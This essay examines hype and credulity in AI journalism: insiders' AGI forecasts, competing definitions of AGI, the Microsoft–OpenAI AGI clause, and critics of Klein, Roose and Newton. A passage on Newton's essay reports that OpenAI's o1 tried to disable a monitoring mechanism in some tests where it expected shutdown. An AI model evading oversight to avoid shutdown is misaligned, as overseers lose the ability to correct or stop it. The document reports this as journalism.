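# Hype and credulity in AI journalism, and the use of trend lines as evidence that AGI is near

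## What is in dispute, and the terms it uses

In March 2025 Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at the New York Times, told his audience that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about to arrive. AGI roughly means AI that can do almost any cognitive task a person can do, but there is no agreed test for it. Klein based his claim mainly on what people had told him. "Person after person" from AI companies and from government had come to him saying they expected AGI in two to three years, according to CJR's *Q&A* (2025), an interview in the Columbia Journalism Review. In The New York Times' *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, the published description of the episode, Klein identifies them as people who work in AI labs, researchers who follow that work and former White House officials. His guest, Ben Buchanan, had been the Biden White House's top adviser on AI, and Klein said he invited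 Buchanan partly because Buchanan had no ties to any lab.

Max Read, a journalist who writes the newsletter Read Max, answered the same week. He wrote that insiders had been saying such things privately for years, and that even the smartest of them had little credibility left in predicting dates. Klein's audience could not check what his callers knew, or whether they had all heard it from one another.

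The argument has continued ever since, and there are three main positions. Klein and his Times colleague Kevin Roose think AGI may be close and that most people, including journalists, underrate what is coming. Read and other critics think such reporting accepts an ill-defined claim, on thin evidence, from people who have a stake in it. A third group thinks warnings of catastrophe also serve the AI industry and that reporters repeat them without examining them. Bode (2026) makes this charge bluntly in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*.

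### Hype and credulity

People on every side use "hype" and "credulity" to pass judgment, so neutral definitions help. Hype is any claim about a technology that goes beyond the evidence offered for it, whoever makes it. Credulity is accepting a claim on less evidence than it needs. Under both definitions, the claim may still be true.

A promise can be hype when it is made and still come true, as speech recognition shows. Pieraccini (2026), in *The AI Illusion*, recalls that in the 1990s he and many colleagues believed natural spoken dialogue with machines was a few years away, and that they kept promising it every year for decades. Bill Gates was the most persistent. A list of his public predictions from 1997 to 2005 gives six different years, ranging from 2002 to 2015, by which speech recognition would be mainstream. Meeting the expectations took nearly thirty more years and a completely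 different technology. A reporter who printed one of Gates's dates as fact was credulous, and so was anyone who concluded from the missed dates that it would never happen.

Reporters can also be too credulous of sceptics. In his reply to Klein, Read wrote of growing evidence that progress in AI capability was slowing. He may have had good grounds, but a reporter who repeated the claim on his word alone would have made the same mistake he saw Klein making.

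The critics can point to history. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), an encyclopedia article by a linguist who is one of the field's best-known critics, recounts how American funders cut AI research after the ALPAC report of 1966, and British funders did the same after the Lighthill report of 1973. Both reports described great enthusiasm and poor results. That record is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't settle what the evidence will show this time.

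### What a rising score measures

ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, which are programs trained on a very large body of text to predict which word is likely to come next. A model writes by making that prediction repeatedly. Companies then train the models further to follow instructions, and many newer ones write out intermediate steps before answering, or search the web.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which each model receives a score. A trend line is a line fitted to the scores of successive models, plotted against their release dates. Extrapolation is extending that line past the last data point to predict later scores.

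Take an invented case. A benchmark has 100 questions, and the best model answers 20 of them in 2023, 40 in 2024 and 60 in 2025. The trend line is

score = 20 + 20 × (year − 2023)

and by extrapolation the best model of 2027 will answer all 100. It will also answer 120 out of 100 in 2028, so the line has to bend somewhere. But suppose the forecast for 2027 comes true. What would anyone then know? That a model can answer these hundred questions, and probably others much like them.

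"Scores are rising" is therefore a statement about a test. It supports the conclusion that general intelligence is near only if the test's tasks represent a much wider range of abilities, the rise continues, and some value on the vertical axis corresponds to AGI. In the invented case, no value does. The best-known trend line in the debate avoids the ceiling at 100 by plotting a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long people need to do the task.

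Bender disputes the first of these steps. She accepts that testing a system on data its developers held back is standard practice, and that it measures how well the system handles examples beyond those used to build it. She objects to using benchmarks as proxies for something far larger, as when researchers treated SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks, as a measure of general language understanding. She argues that claims about a system's "capabilities" lack support without a theory of how it produces its answers.

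That is too strict as a general rule. Employers and licensing boards routinely infer ability from finite tests without a theory of the brain. They rely on long experience of which human abilities go together. For example, someone who passes a bar exam can nearly always take a phone message. Nobody can assume that the same abilities go together in a language model, so researchers have to test widely to find out which ones do. How much a rising score on one benchmark matters depends on what they find.

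### What would count as AGI

The last step, from a score to AGI, needs a definition of AGI, and existing definitions differ a good deal. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Buchanan told Klein that the canonical definition was "a system capable of doing almost any cognitive task a human can do". *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*, a Reuters commentary from early 2026, describes a test from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who would wait for world economic growth of 10%. The strangest definition is a financial one in a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI.

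| Whose definition | A system is AGI if it... | What an observer would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | outperforms people, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | performance across the economy's jobs, weighted by value |
| Ben Buchanan (2025) | can do almost any cognitive task a person can do | performance on a list of cognitive tasks, plus a rule for "almost" |
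| Microsoft and OpenAI (2023 agreement) | can generate about $100 billion in profits | expected profits, as OpenAI's board judges them |
| Satya Nadella (2025) | brings the world economy to 10% growth | published growth figures |

Even definitions of AGI that look alike can set different standards. Buchanan's system has to *do* almost any cognitive task, so a machine as good as an ordinary person would pass. In the Times's description of the same episode, AGI can *beat* humans at almost any cognitive task, which is a much higher bar. CJR's version drops the "almost", so a single persistent failure would disqualify a system. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "generally smarter than humans". Reuters raises two problems with the charter's wording, asking whether anyone could measure a system's performance at work before companies deployed it, and what to conclude if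 law or ethics slowed them down.

The definitions give different answers for GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI released in 2026. *The AGI Inquisition* (Monroe, 2026), a hostile account, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, greeted it as the start of the age of AGI. Suppose Astra can do almost any task a person could do at a keyboard. Then it is AGI, or very nearly, by Buchanan's definition. It may well not be AGI by the charter's, because people earn a large part of their living from physical work such as lifting, driving, nursing and building, and a model without a body does not outperform them at that. If physical work made up 40% of the value of all work, Astra would have to beat people at more than five-sixths of the rest to reach "most". It fails Nadella's test, since the world economy is growing far more slowly than 10% a year.

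The profit test measures something different from all of these. A model that wrote excellent software but could do little else might earn $100 billion, and it would then count as AGI under the contract while falling far short of Buchanan's definition.

So there is no single answer to whether Klein's callers were right. They forecast AGI two to three years from March 2025, which means between March 2027 and March 2028, and those dates have not arrived. But Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed. If he was right, the forecast came true within the year. Read proposes dropping the term "AGI".

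### The clause that put a price on AGI

For nearly seven years, a good deal of money depended on what "AGI" meant. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 in exchange for access to its technology, but Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the companies had copied the definition in OpenAI's charter almost word for word.

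In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had set a financial test for AGI, as recounted in *OpenAI goes to court as AGI loses its meaning*, an issue of the reporter Alex Heath's newsletter Sources, and in Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. Read, quoting the same report, notes that declaring AGI was left to the "reasonable discretion" of OpenAI's board. The $100 billion figure has no connection with any level of intelligence. For comparison, Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 set a target of $92 billion for its return, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

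In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. The panel mattered because OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, and Reuters expected those payments to essentially stop if AGI arrived. On 27 April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the payments would run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", subject to a total cap. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, but it now lasts through 2032 whether or not AGI arrives. Willison and Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies.

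This removes one of the critics' arguments. In April 2025 Read told CJR that journalists who treated AGI as real were doing Altman a favour, partly because OpenAI's board could declare AGI and leave Microsoft behind. His broader point, that talk of an imminent breakthrough helps AI companies raise money, doesn't depend on the clause. The term may also still have financial consequences elsewhere. Reuters cites a report in The Information that a large part of Amazon's recent investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

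### From ChatGPT to the autumn of 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Read dated a first wave of hype from then through most of 2023, when the loudest voices expected AI to transform society almost at once. A backlash followed when the transformation did not happen by the earliest predicted dates and many AI products turned out badly. By his account, a reaction against that backlash began in December 2024, when the technology writer Casey Newton published an essay called "The phony comforts of AI skepticism". Nate Silver, the election forecaster, complained in January 2025 that the American left was ignoring AI. Klein's interview came out on 4 March, followed shortly by Roose's column and then by a similar piece by Joshua Rothman in The New Yorker. Read attributed the change of mood to more than rumour. He granted that models had become much more reliable since 2022 and that more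 people had found real uses for them.

In April 2026, the month the Microsoft clause ended, OpenAI published new principles that put less emphasis on a future AGI and more on the present (Heise, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026). Over the summer, AI companies publicised models that found security flaws and made breakthroughs in mathematics, and the press covered both heavily. Gebru and Bender replied in *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, an opinion piece in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, that poor security explained the hacking incidents and that the mathematics was less new than it looked. Their second point is about the originality of the results, not the correctness of the proofs.

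In September attention moved from when AGI would arrive to whether AI might kill people. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at the AI company Anthropic for four months, resigned and said that AI posed an existential risk to humankind. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, called the press's interest a misdirection from a deadlier problem, regulators that no longer function. A week later Linehan (2026), in the Irish Times media column *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, wrote that the coverage offered uncomfortably few answers. In October Kevin Roose was promoting his book *The AGI Chronicles*. KLCC's public radio item on the book, *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds driving the AI race* (2026), opens by remarking that in the past month or so the world seemed to be waking up to warnings that rogue AI could kill everyone on earth.

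## The case that AGI is near and reporters should say so

When warnings about AI filled the news in the autumn of 2026, a small group of journalists had been asking their colleagues to take AGI seriously for almost two years. Their pieces differ in tone, and some contain no forecast at all. Side by side, they make an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

- The people closest to the technology expect AGI within a few years.
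- AI systems already do work that people value, and they keep improving.
- Preparing for AGI too late would cost much more than preparing too early.
- So the press should treat AGI as a live prospect and tell its readers so.

The arguments in this section rest on different premises, so a reader who rejects one premise still has to answer the others. Casey Newton's Platformer essay, *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, rests almost entirely on what AI already does and gives no date for AGI. Newton writes that nobody knows whether current language models will lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Klein and Roose both rely on insiders, but Roose worded his advice to hold even if the insiders were wrong by ten years. Rothman cares most about preparing, as does Shakeel Hashim in *The media reckons with AGI*, which he wrote for Nieman Lab, a site about the news business.

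### What the insiders expect

Klein's callers told him AGI was two to three years away. His guest, Buchanan, thought transformative AI was likely before the end of the decade, according to Timothy B. Lee's article *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* in Understanding AI. A few months earlier, Hashim had reported that many people at AI companies expected AGI within two years, and that even Yann LeCun, then at Meta and a long-time sceptic, expected it within a decade or two. He added that independent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton agreed.

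The witnesses agreed only that AGI is achievable and worth thinking about now. Two years and twenty years are very different forecasts, and a newsroom that planned around the shorter one would look foolish if the longer one came true.

Hashim also quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Senate that AGI is "an entirely serious goal" for the companies. Her testimony counters the common claim that executives invented AGI talk as a marketing stunt. It doesn't show that they will succeed, since people can sincerely pursue a goal and miss it. Hashim acknowledges that people have wrongly thought AGI imminent before and that today's insiders could be wrong too. He asks reporters only to consider the possibility that AGI is near.

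In his interview with Buchanan, Klein pressed him on why the Biden administration had planned so little for the disruption AGI would bring. A reader who commented on Read's newsletter drew a harsher lesson from the exchange, that officials hadn't planned because they didn't really believe AGI was coming. People's actions are a fair test of their beliefs, but governments also fail to plan for things they fully expect, such as pandemics.

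### What AI already does

Newton had just come back from the Curve, a conference in Berkeley for AI engineers, safety researchers, academics and people who had worked in government. The distance between two groups of critics struck him there. Those he calls internal critics, who work on AI at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic or study it, think it is "real and dangerous". He sums up the view of external critics, who write about AI on social networks and in newsletters, as "AI is fake and sucks". He sided with the internal critics.

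To show that AI is real, Newton starts with usage and spending. ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users at the time, and technology companies planned to spend about a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure in 2025. He then lists uses of AI from 2024. An Australian bank said it had halved customers' losses to scams. AI had reproduced the lost voice of a patient with ALS, pieced together fragments of the epic of Gilgamesh, and let persecuted Venezuelan journalists deliver the news through digital avatars. Hundreds of thousands of people had formed intimate relationships with chatbots. Newton keeps a file of such stories, and he wrote that it had grown faster as the year went on.

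Newton's growing file of AI uses is weak evidence that AI is becoming more capable, because companies were announcing more uses and he was looking for them. Investment reflects what investors believe, and he concedes that they sometimes misjudge a whole sector, as they did with clean technology in the 2000s. But the list is more than enough to answer the people he was arguing against, who thought AI was useless.

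Klein drew his evidence of useful work from his own experience. He had asked Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, about the tension between James Madison's constitutional design and today's polarised parties. He said that within minutes it produced something at least as good as the median of what his own teams could do in days. Klein has spent years judging such work, so his opinion counts for something, but he was judging a single report on a subject that others had already written about at length. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, whom Read quotes, warned that the report format was impressing people who underestimated how hard it is to fact-check ten pages.

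### The floor and the ceiling

Newton's sharpest criticism is that sceptics focus on the easy tasks that AI models still get wrong, such as counting the r's in "strawberry", while developers are making the models capable of harder tasks.

His main example is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University. Marcus had pointed out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was terrible at arithmetic, and that its successor GPT-3 proposed absurd solutions to everyday problems. By 2023 GPT-4 was answering Marcus's old prompts correctly. The blogger Scott Alexander had described this pattern in 2022. In his account, a critic finds trivial tasks that a new model fails and says they require true intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critic finds slightly less trivial ones.

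Newton printed Marcus's reply, which was that new models may have learned the exact examples critics publish and still fail on slight variations. GPT-4's success with the original prompts doesn't settle whether he is right, but anyone can test the claim by changing the details in those prompts. Marcus also doubted that more data and computing power alone would get generative AI to powerful AI. He was less impressed than Newton that scaling had worked so far, and said, "Babies double in size every month or two until they don't." But he told Newton that AI would definitely improve and that powerful AI would arrive.

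For judging danger, the ceiling mostly matters more than the floor, since a criminal who tries a hundred ways into a network needs only one that works. Newton cites Amazon's chief security officer, CJ Moses, who said that hostile attempts against the company had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million within six or seven months. That figure covers all attempts and doesn't show how many involved AI. Newton also cites o1, then a new OpenAI model. OpenAI reported that o1 tried to disable a monitoring mechanism in 5% of the tests that led it to expect a shutdown. Newton thought there was probably no reason to panic, because OpenAI had given the model free rein to misbehave. But he worried that people waiting for the bubble to burst would see only the new $200-a-month price.

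For AGI, a model's weakest abilities matter at least as much as its strongest. Buchanan's definition requires AGI to do almost any cognitive task, so a model that solves hard mathematics but can't keep track of a shopping list doesn't meet it. Improvement in the strongest abilities therefore supports Newton's conclusion, that AI is real and dangerous, much better than it supports the claim that AGI is near. That claim also needs evidence that the weakest abilities are improving. Newer models pass Marcus's old prompts, which is some evidence of this if Marcus is wrong about why they pass.

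Newton's division of the critics into two camps has held up less well. Willison (2024), in *11th December 2024*, shared a reply by the educator Benjamin Riley, who counted at least nine groups of sceptics. Riley put Willison among those who find the technology worth understanding and enjoy exposing its deficiencies, and Willison thought that was about right. Marcus doesn't fit the scheme either, since he once sold a machine-learning company to Uber and, as Newton admits, "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly". In *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, Marcus called some of the essay "dead-on" but said that overall it was one of the most poorly considered Newton had written. The scheme also leaves out Karpf's view, in *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, that AI is real and its hype manufactured. According to Marcus,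 in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Newton still thought the framing fair. Some critics do fit Newton's description. Read, himself a critic of AGI talk, wrote that smug wholesale dismissals of AI on the social network Bluesky often annoyed him too.

### The argument from precaution

In his March 2025 column "Why I'm Feeling the A.G.I.", Roose predicted that one or more companies would claim to have created AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly in 2025. A company could fulfill that forecast merely by making the claim, and Altman's remark in late 2025 arguably did so. Roose also wrote that people should start preparing for AGI now even if it came in 2036, and this point supports his case more than the forecast does. AGIRecord, an anonymous website that logs such predictions, quotes both passages.

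This is how people reason about insurance. Let p be the chance that AGI arrives in the period one is planning for, B the harm that preparation would prevent if it did arrive, and C the cost of preparing, which society pays either way. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × B > C

If the probability that AGI arrives soon is 10%, preparation has to prevent harm worth more than ten times its cost to be worthwhile, and at 2%, more than fifty times. Someone who thinks AGI is unlikely this decade can accept this reasoning, and Marcus accepts part of it. In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, he complains that Klein is too certain that AGI is imminent, but completely agrees that it will matter a lot when it comes.

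The difficulty is that B, the harm that preparation would prevent, may be far smaller than the harm AGI would do. Klein himself said that society was unprepared partly because "it's not clear what it would mean to prepare". Understanding AI asked everyone who wants policymakers to take AGI seriously what that would mean in practice. If nobody knows which measures would help, B is small however bad the event, and the sensible response is the modest one of finding out. That is largely what these journalists want. They ask for more reporting and a public argument about what AI should and shouldn't do.

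In WNYC Studios' *Why the Tech Giant Nvidia May Own the Future*, an episode of The New Yorker's radio programme, Rothman describes two futures to the magazine's editor, David Remnick. In one, the technology arrives next year or the year after, and people have little chance to intervene. In the other, it takes a while, and they can still set limits. Rothman's advice applies to the slower future. So early warnings in the press do the most good if AGI is some years off, and the least if the insiders with the shortest timelines are right, because no newspaper series will produce working institutions in eighteen months.

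He compares AI to smartphones. In 2025 his school district was debating whether to ban phones in schools, long after phones had changed everyone's habits, and he wants people to start thinking about AI earlier. He suggests a law against computers that pretend to be adults and prey on children. He wants teachers and parents to speak up if they don't want screens to replace teachers. He also worries about AI that sets criminal sentences or decides who gets Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes.

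None of these proposals needs a forecast of AGI, and neither does a dedicated AI regulator, which both Newton and Marcus want. Such measures would probably be worth their cost with the AI that already exists, so they pass the test even if p is close to zero. A plan for the disappearance of most office jobs, by contrast, would be expensive and useful only if something like AGI arrived, and few governments will draw one up while the press treats the prospect as science fiction. Preparations of that kind require p to be more than a guess, so the argument from precaution still depends on the evidence about insiders and rising ability.

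C may also be larger than it looks. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the race to AGI gives governments an excuse not to act while current AI affects their citizens. It adds that the Biden and Trump administrations both used investment, executive authority and regulatory inaction to push American companies ahead. On that account, officials who believed in AGI prepared for it by helping to build it first. Read objects that AGI talk turns a gradual process into a single deadline, and that until then people can only prepare for it by any means. He writes that this urgency mainly serves the people who profit from it.

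These drawbacks are real, but they are reasons to choose preparations carefully, not to avoid preparing. They are also a reason for reporters to write that AGI "may be coming" rather than "is coming". Reporters can't control what officials do with the news, but they can control how certain they make it sound, and the possibility of AGI is enough to justify precautions.

### The comparison with climate change

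Hashim argues for early coverage by comparing AGI to climate change. In 1988 James Hansen, a NASA scientist, told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. Hashim writes that journalists then spent decades presenting two sides, which led the public and policymakers to take the problem much less seriously than they should have. He fears that newsrooms are making the same mistake with AGI.

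The obvious objection is that Hansen had much more science behind him. Physicists had measured how carbon dioxide absorbs heat in the nineteenth century, and instruments on Mauna Loa in Hawaii had recorded its rising concentration since 1958. Nobody has a comparable theory of how much data and computing power would produce general intelligence, or whether any amount would. Climate scientists also had no product to sell, and the companies with the most money at stake wanted the warnings to be wrong, whereas many of the AI forecasts come from companies that stand to gain. Hashim's appeal to Bengio and Hinton partly answers this, and Hinton did quit his job at Google to warn people about the risks, but a few eminent scientists are not a consensus. There is also no agreed remedy for AGI, as there was for warming once people knew that burning coal, oil and gas caused it.

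Hashim's side can answer that precaution doesn't require certainty, and the history of climate coverage supports them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, was founded only in 1988 and published its first assessment in 1990. An editor who waited for that assessment would have missed two years of the story, and waiting until nobody prominent objected would have meant missing decades of it.

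That supports about half of the analogy. Reporters should cover a serious warning before the experts agree on it. But Hashim's complaint about climate coverage is mostly about false balance, and balance is false only when the experts have largely settled a question. They haven't settled when AGI will come, so a reporter who quotes Marcus next to a lab scientist accurately represents expert opinion.

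Another of Hashim's arguments needs no analogy. Almost everyone who was seriously thinking about imminent AGI worked at an AI company, he wrote, and without regulation those companies could make decisions for all of humanity alone. If they are so much as trying to build AGI, the public has an interest in knowing about it, whatever the odds. (Hashim has a stake in the remedy, which he discloses. He was grants director at Tarbell, an organisation that funds AI reporting, and he recommends that newsrooms invest more in it.)

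### How they answer the charge of hype

Klein told listeners who doubted him that AI is "not web3" and "not vaporware". Web3 was a plan to rebuild the internet on the technology behind cryptocurrencies, and vaporware is a product that a company advertises and never delivers. His reason was that much of what he was describing already existed. Read later told CJR that he would love to see a prominent believer in AI explain why it will succeed when crypto didn't turn out as promised. Newton's figures on use begin to answer Read, though they show that people want chatbots and provide little evidence about AGI.

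Read also disputed that journalists underestimate AI. He told CJR that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest papers are plainly not sceptics. Hashim had said that most journalists scoff at AGI. Both could be right, since a few columnists can set the tone of the coverage even if their colleagues dismiss AGI.

In the most direct exchange on the subject, Remnick asked Rothman whether the technology was coming so soon "because Sam Altman says it is". Rothman replied that in the fast scenario it comes because AI will learn to improve itself. That is a better answer than a list of important people who agree, because it gives a mechanism that outsiders can look for signs of, although in 2025 it was still a forecast.

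Roose treats closeness to insiders as his job. In an interview about his methods, he told Jasmine Sun, a writer who was helping him with his book on the AGI race, that he takes important conversations out of an insular world and exposes them to a wider audience, as he had done with evangelical students and young bankers. He recognizes the insularity, and said that people at the leading labs often struggled to care about politics or hobbies, or to read books without some parallel to AI. He also told Sun that accuracy is essential but that "what matters is moving people", and that a reporter who tells a story through one person risks picking an unrepresentative case. The risk is sizeable when the story is a disputed forecast, because the people who make the best characters are often the ones who believe most strongly.

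Roose says on his website that the finished book, *The AGI Chronicles*, draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That makes it good evidence of what such people believe and how long they have believed it. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) reports that the billionaires behind the technology have been fighting over the possibility of rogue AI for a decade or more. So some of them were worried years before they had a chatbot to sell, although they were already raising money and recruiting.

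Trade reviewers liked the book. Kirkus Reviews (2026) called it the best single explainer of how AI came about and what might happen next. Publishers Weekly found it "clear-eyed" and "deeply reported", as quoted by the publisher in Macmillan Library's *Starred Review Roundup (9/2/2026)* (2026). In *Is the Superintelligence Debate Over?*, a review for The New Republic, Bacharach (2026) is warier. He used a cheap OpenAI model to list the book's many characters, and he says that the extreme sceptics who see no use in these tools are wrong. But he also thinks the public is right to distrust executives who are "by turns messianic and apocalyptic". He therefore accepts Newton's point that the tools are already useful, but remains suspicious of the people Klein and Roose rely on.

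Roose's emphasis has shifted since 2025. In his column that year, he asked readers to believe that AGI might be close. In his book, he worries that "we are running out of time to align [the machines] with our values". CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI* takes its headline from his remark that people now face "very intelligent, charming sociopaths". His website describes the 2025 column as explaining why "we should take the possibility of transformative AI seriously". That claim is milder than the column's, which gave years for AGI's arrival, and much easier to defend. He has also left the Times for The Atlantic. He and Newton now host Machine Gods, which is billed, presumably as a joke, as the official podcast of the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI progress runs beyond human control.

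## The case that such reporting is credulous

The critics of Klein, Roose and Newton agree that reporters believe too much, but they disagree about much else, and some of their complaints have held up much better than others. Read dislikes the term AGI but uses AI tools and enjoys some of them. David Karpf, a political scientist at George Washington University, accepts that the tools work but rejects the future their makers promise. In 2025 Marcus doubted that people who can't program would get AI to write software that works well. A writer at Defector, a sports and culture website, objects to calling the models intelligent at all.

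### The trouble with "AGI"

Read suggests three things readers might expect when a columnist announces that AGI is coming soon: a lab may be about to switch on a superintelligence, software may be about to take over people's email jobs, or AI companies may simply be about to stop losing money. He thinks no test could settle whether AGI has arrived, because intelligence is a social and cultural concept whose meaning keeps shifting.

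That goes too far. Poverty is a social concept too, but governments still draw a poverty line and count the people below it. The line is partly arbitrary, but the count is useful to anyone who knows where the line is. Someone could draw such a line for AGI, starting from Buchanan's definition. The vagueness of "AGI" is a good reason to ask for a definition every time a source uses the term.

Read's objection to treating a gradual process as a single event is stronger. He told CJR that people picture AGI's arrival as Dr Frankenstein throwing the switch, and that there will be no morning when everyone agrees it has arrived. So far he has been right. Altman has in effect announced AGI twice, in late 2025 and again when GPT-6 Astra came out. In between, Sloan (2026) declared in *AGI is here (and I feel fine)* that it had already arrived and that nobody would ever know exactly when.

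Read also thinks journalists who announce AGI become part of the industry, because they help it raise money. He would rather they described how AI is already changing business, culture and politics. He likes the comparison between AI and the printing press. On that view, AI could be the biggest story of the age without being a new mind.

An obvious reply is that the AI industry uses the term "AGI" in its planning. A reporter who refused to use it couldn't explain OpenAI's charter or its old contract with Microsoft. Read concedes that people in the industry talk this way, but says journalists should keep some distance from them.

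Reporters can satisfy both sides by explaining the term "AGI" without adopting it. For example, they can replace "AGI is coming" with "The company expects to build software that outperforms people at most paid work," so that readers know what the company is planning and can later check whether it succeeded.

Jarvis (2026), in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, extends the complaint to "safety", "regulation" and even "future", which he says AI executives use in their own way. He was responding to a Politico headline about the "AI doomers" who had won in the November midterm elections, who were safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates. Jarvis uses "doomer" only for people in the industry who say their own technology could doom humankind and want control of it anyway. That definition is partisan too, and it leaves out everyone outside the industry who fears the same thing. But he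 is right that a headline can mislead when writer and reader understand its main word differently.

### Roose's lunch app

In early 2025 Roose wrote a Times column about building apps with AI. He had never written code. He described what he wanted in a sentence or two, and an AI model wrote the program. One app, LunchBox Buddy, suggested lunches from a photo of the inside of a fridge. Roose called the experience "mind-blowing".

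In *Decoding (and debunking) Hard Fork's Kevin Roose*, Marcus first asked whether the model had made anything new. He found Deep-food, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub that recognises the ingredients in a fridge photo and generates matching recipes. Finished apps of this kind also existed. The model had presumably trained on such code, so Roose may have seen it reproduce a familiar program. Marcus didn't show that it had copied anything, and a tool that adapts old code to a new user's wishes is still useful. But the demonstration was poor evidence of general ability, and asking for an app that nobody had made would have been a better test.

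Marcus also argued that it is often easy to get a program 80% right and extremely hard to get the remaining 20%, as the makers of driverless cars have found. Roose admitted that the tools were buggy, but Marcus thought Roose never seriously considered how long the bugs might last and had made the same mistake about chatbots' false statements in 2023.

Somebody also has to fix the bugs. A person who can't program may not know how to fix an app that proposes a recipe needing more eggs than there are in the fridge. That error hardly matters, but one in a program that sends emails automatically could do serious harm. Maintaining the code years later is even harder than fixing its first bugs.

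Marcus's last complaint was that the Times had apparently not made Roose run his ideas past experts. He wrote that almost anyone in the field could have told Roose that his examples were too easy to serve as a test. He feared that such enthusiasm would discourage American children from learning to code.

He also wrote that he couldn't imagine non-programmers getting such systems to work well enough, except for very narrow uses. Events have been unkind to that. By February 2026 Read, in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, was describing a widget that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had built for him "with astonishingly little friction". Read has no real coding ability either. (The widget helps assemble his weekly roundups and saves him about ten minutes each time.)

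Professionals changed their habits too. *November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) dates the turning point to November 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models. Fowler reports giving up writing code by hand after almost forty years. For *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, Newport surveyed more than 300 developers that winter, and most described a similar shift. One engineer guessed that a week's task now took him two days. Such guesses are an unreliable measure of time saved, but they are good evidence that working programmers find the tools worth using.

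The objection about repair and maintenance has lasted better. Ewerlöf, an early adopter of AI coding tools who builds products with language models, argues in *Coding is NOT solved* (2026) that code has become much cheaper to create but that whoever owns a program still has to understand it. He allows three cases in which nobody needs to read the code: prototypes, software for personal use, and cyberattacks, where someone else bears the risk. LunchBox Buddy is software for personal use, so Roose gave his readers a fair picture of what they would soon be able to make for themselves. Marcus was right, though, that they could learn little from it about software that other people depend on.

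### Questions the Times didn't ask

More broadly, Marcus charges that the Times's commentators are too easy on AI executives. His main example is Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In August 2023 Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. Marcus's *Hype, Anthropic’s Dario Amodei, the podcasters who love him* treats this as a forecast of AGI that Amodei has since quietly postponed. When Amodei appeared on Hard Fork, the Times podcast that Roose and Newton then hosted, neither brought it up.

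The example is weaker than Marcus makes it. Two to three years from August 2023 is August 2025 to August 2026, and Marcus was writing in March 2025, before that period had begun. Seeming well educated for an hour is also much easier than being able to do almost any cognitive task. The hosts should still have asked Amodei about his earlier prediction. He would have had to say whether he had changed his mind or had meant something else, and listeners could have judged his new dates accordingly.

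Marcus proposed another quick check, comparing Amodei's claim that AI would soon write nearly all code with Anthropic's website, which was advertising plenty of jobs for software engineers. The two are compatible, since engineers can direct and check code they don't type, but listeners would have learned something from hearing Amodei explain this. Newton's boyfriend had recently joined Anthropic. Newton promised that this would not compromise him, but it gave the hosts another reason to press Amodei.

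Klein's interview and Roose's AGI column came out about a week apart, and Marcus wrote that any one piece would have been fine but that the Times kept leaning the same way. He listed more than a dozen sceptics whom it rarely mentioned. He also cited a survey by AAAI, the main American society of AI researchers, in which more than 84% of respondents said that neural networks, the kind of program on which all of today's language models are built, were not enough on their own to reach AGI. That result would have belonged in either column, but it doesn't show when respondents expected AGI, because a researcher may think that neural networks need some addition and also expect someone to find it soon.

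Marcus exempts the paper's news reporters, who he says are still doing an excellent job. A team led by Cade Metz, for example, revealed that the driverless-car company Cruise employed more remote assistants than it had cars. The press as a whole also didn't lean one way for long. By August 2025, critics of the industry were celebrating many sceptical headlines, including one from the Times, in their newsletter *“AI” skepticism went mainstream this week* (Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, 2025).

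### When a report looks reliable

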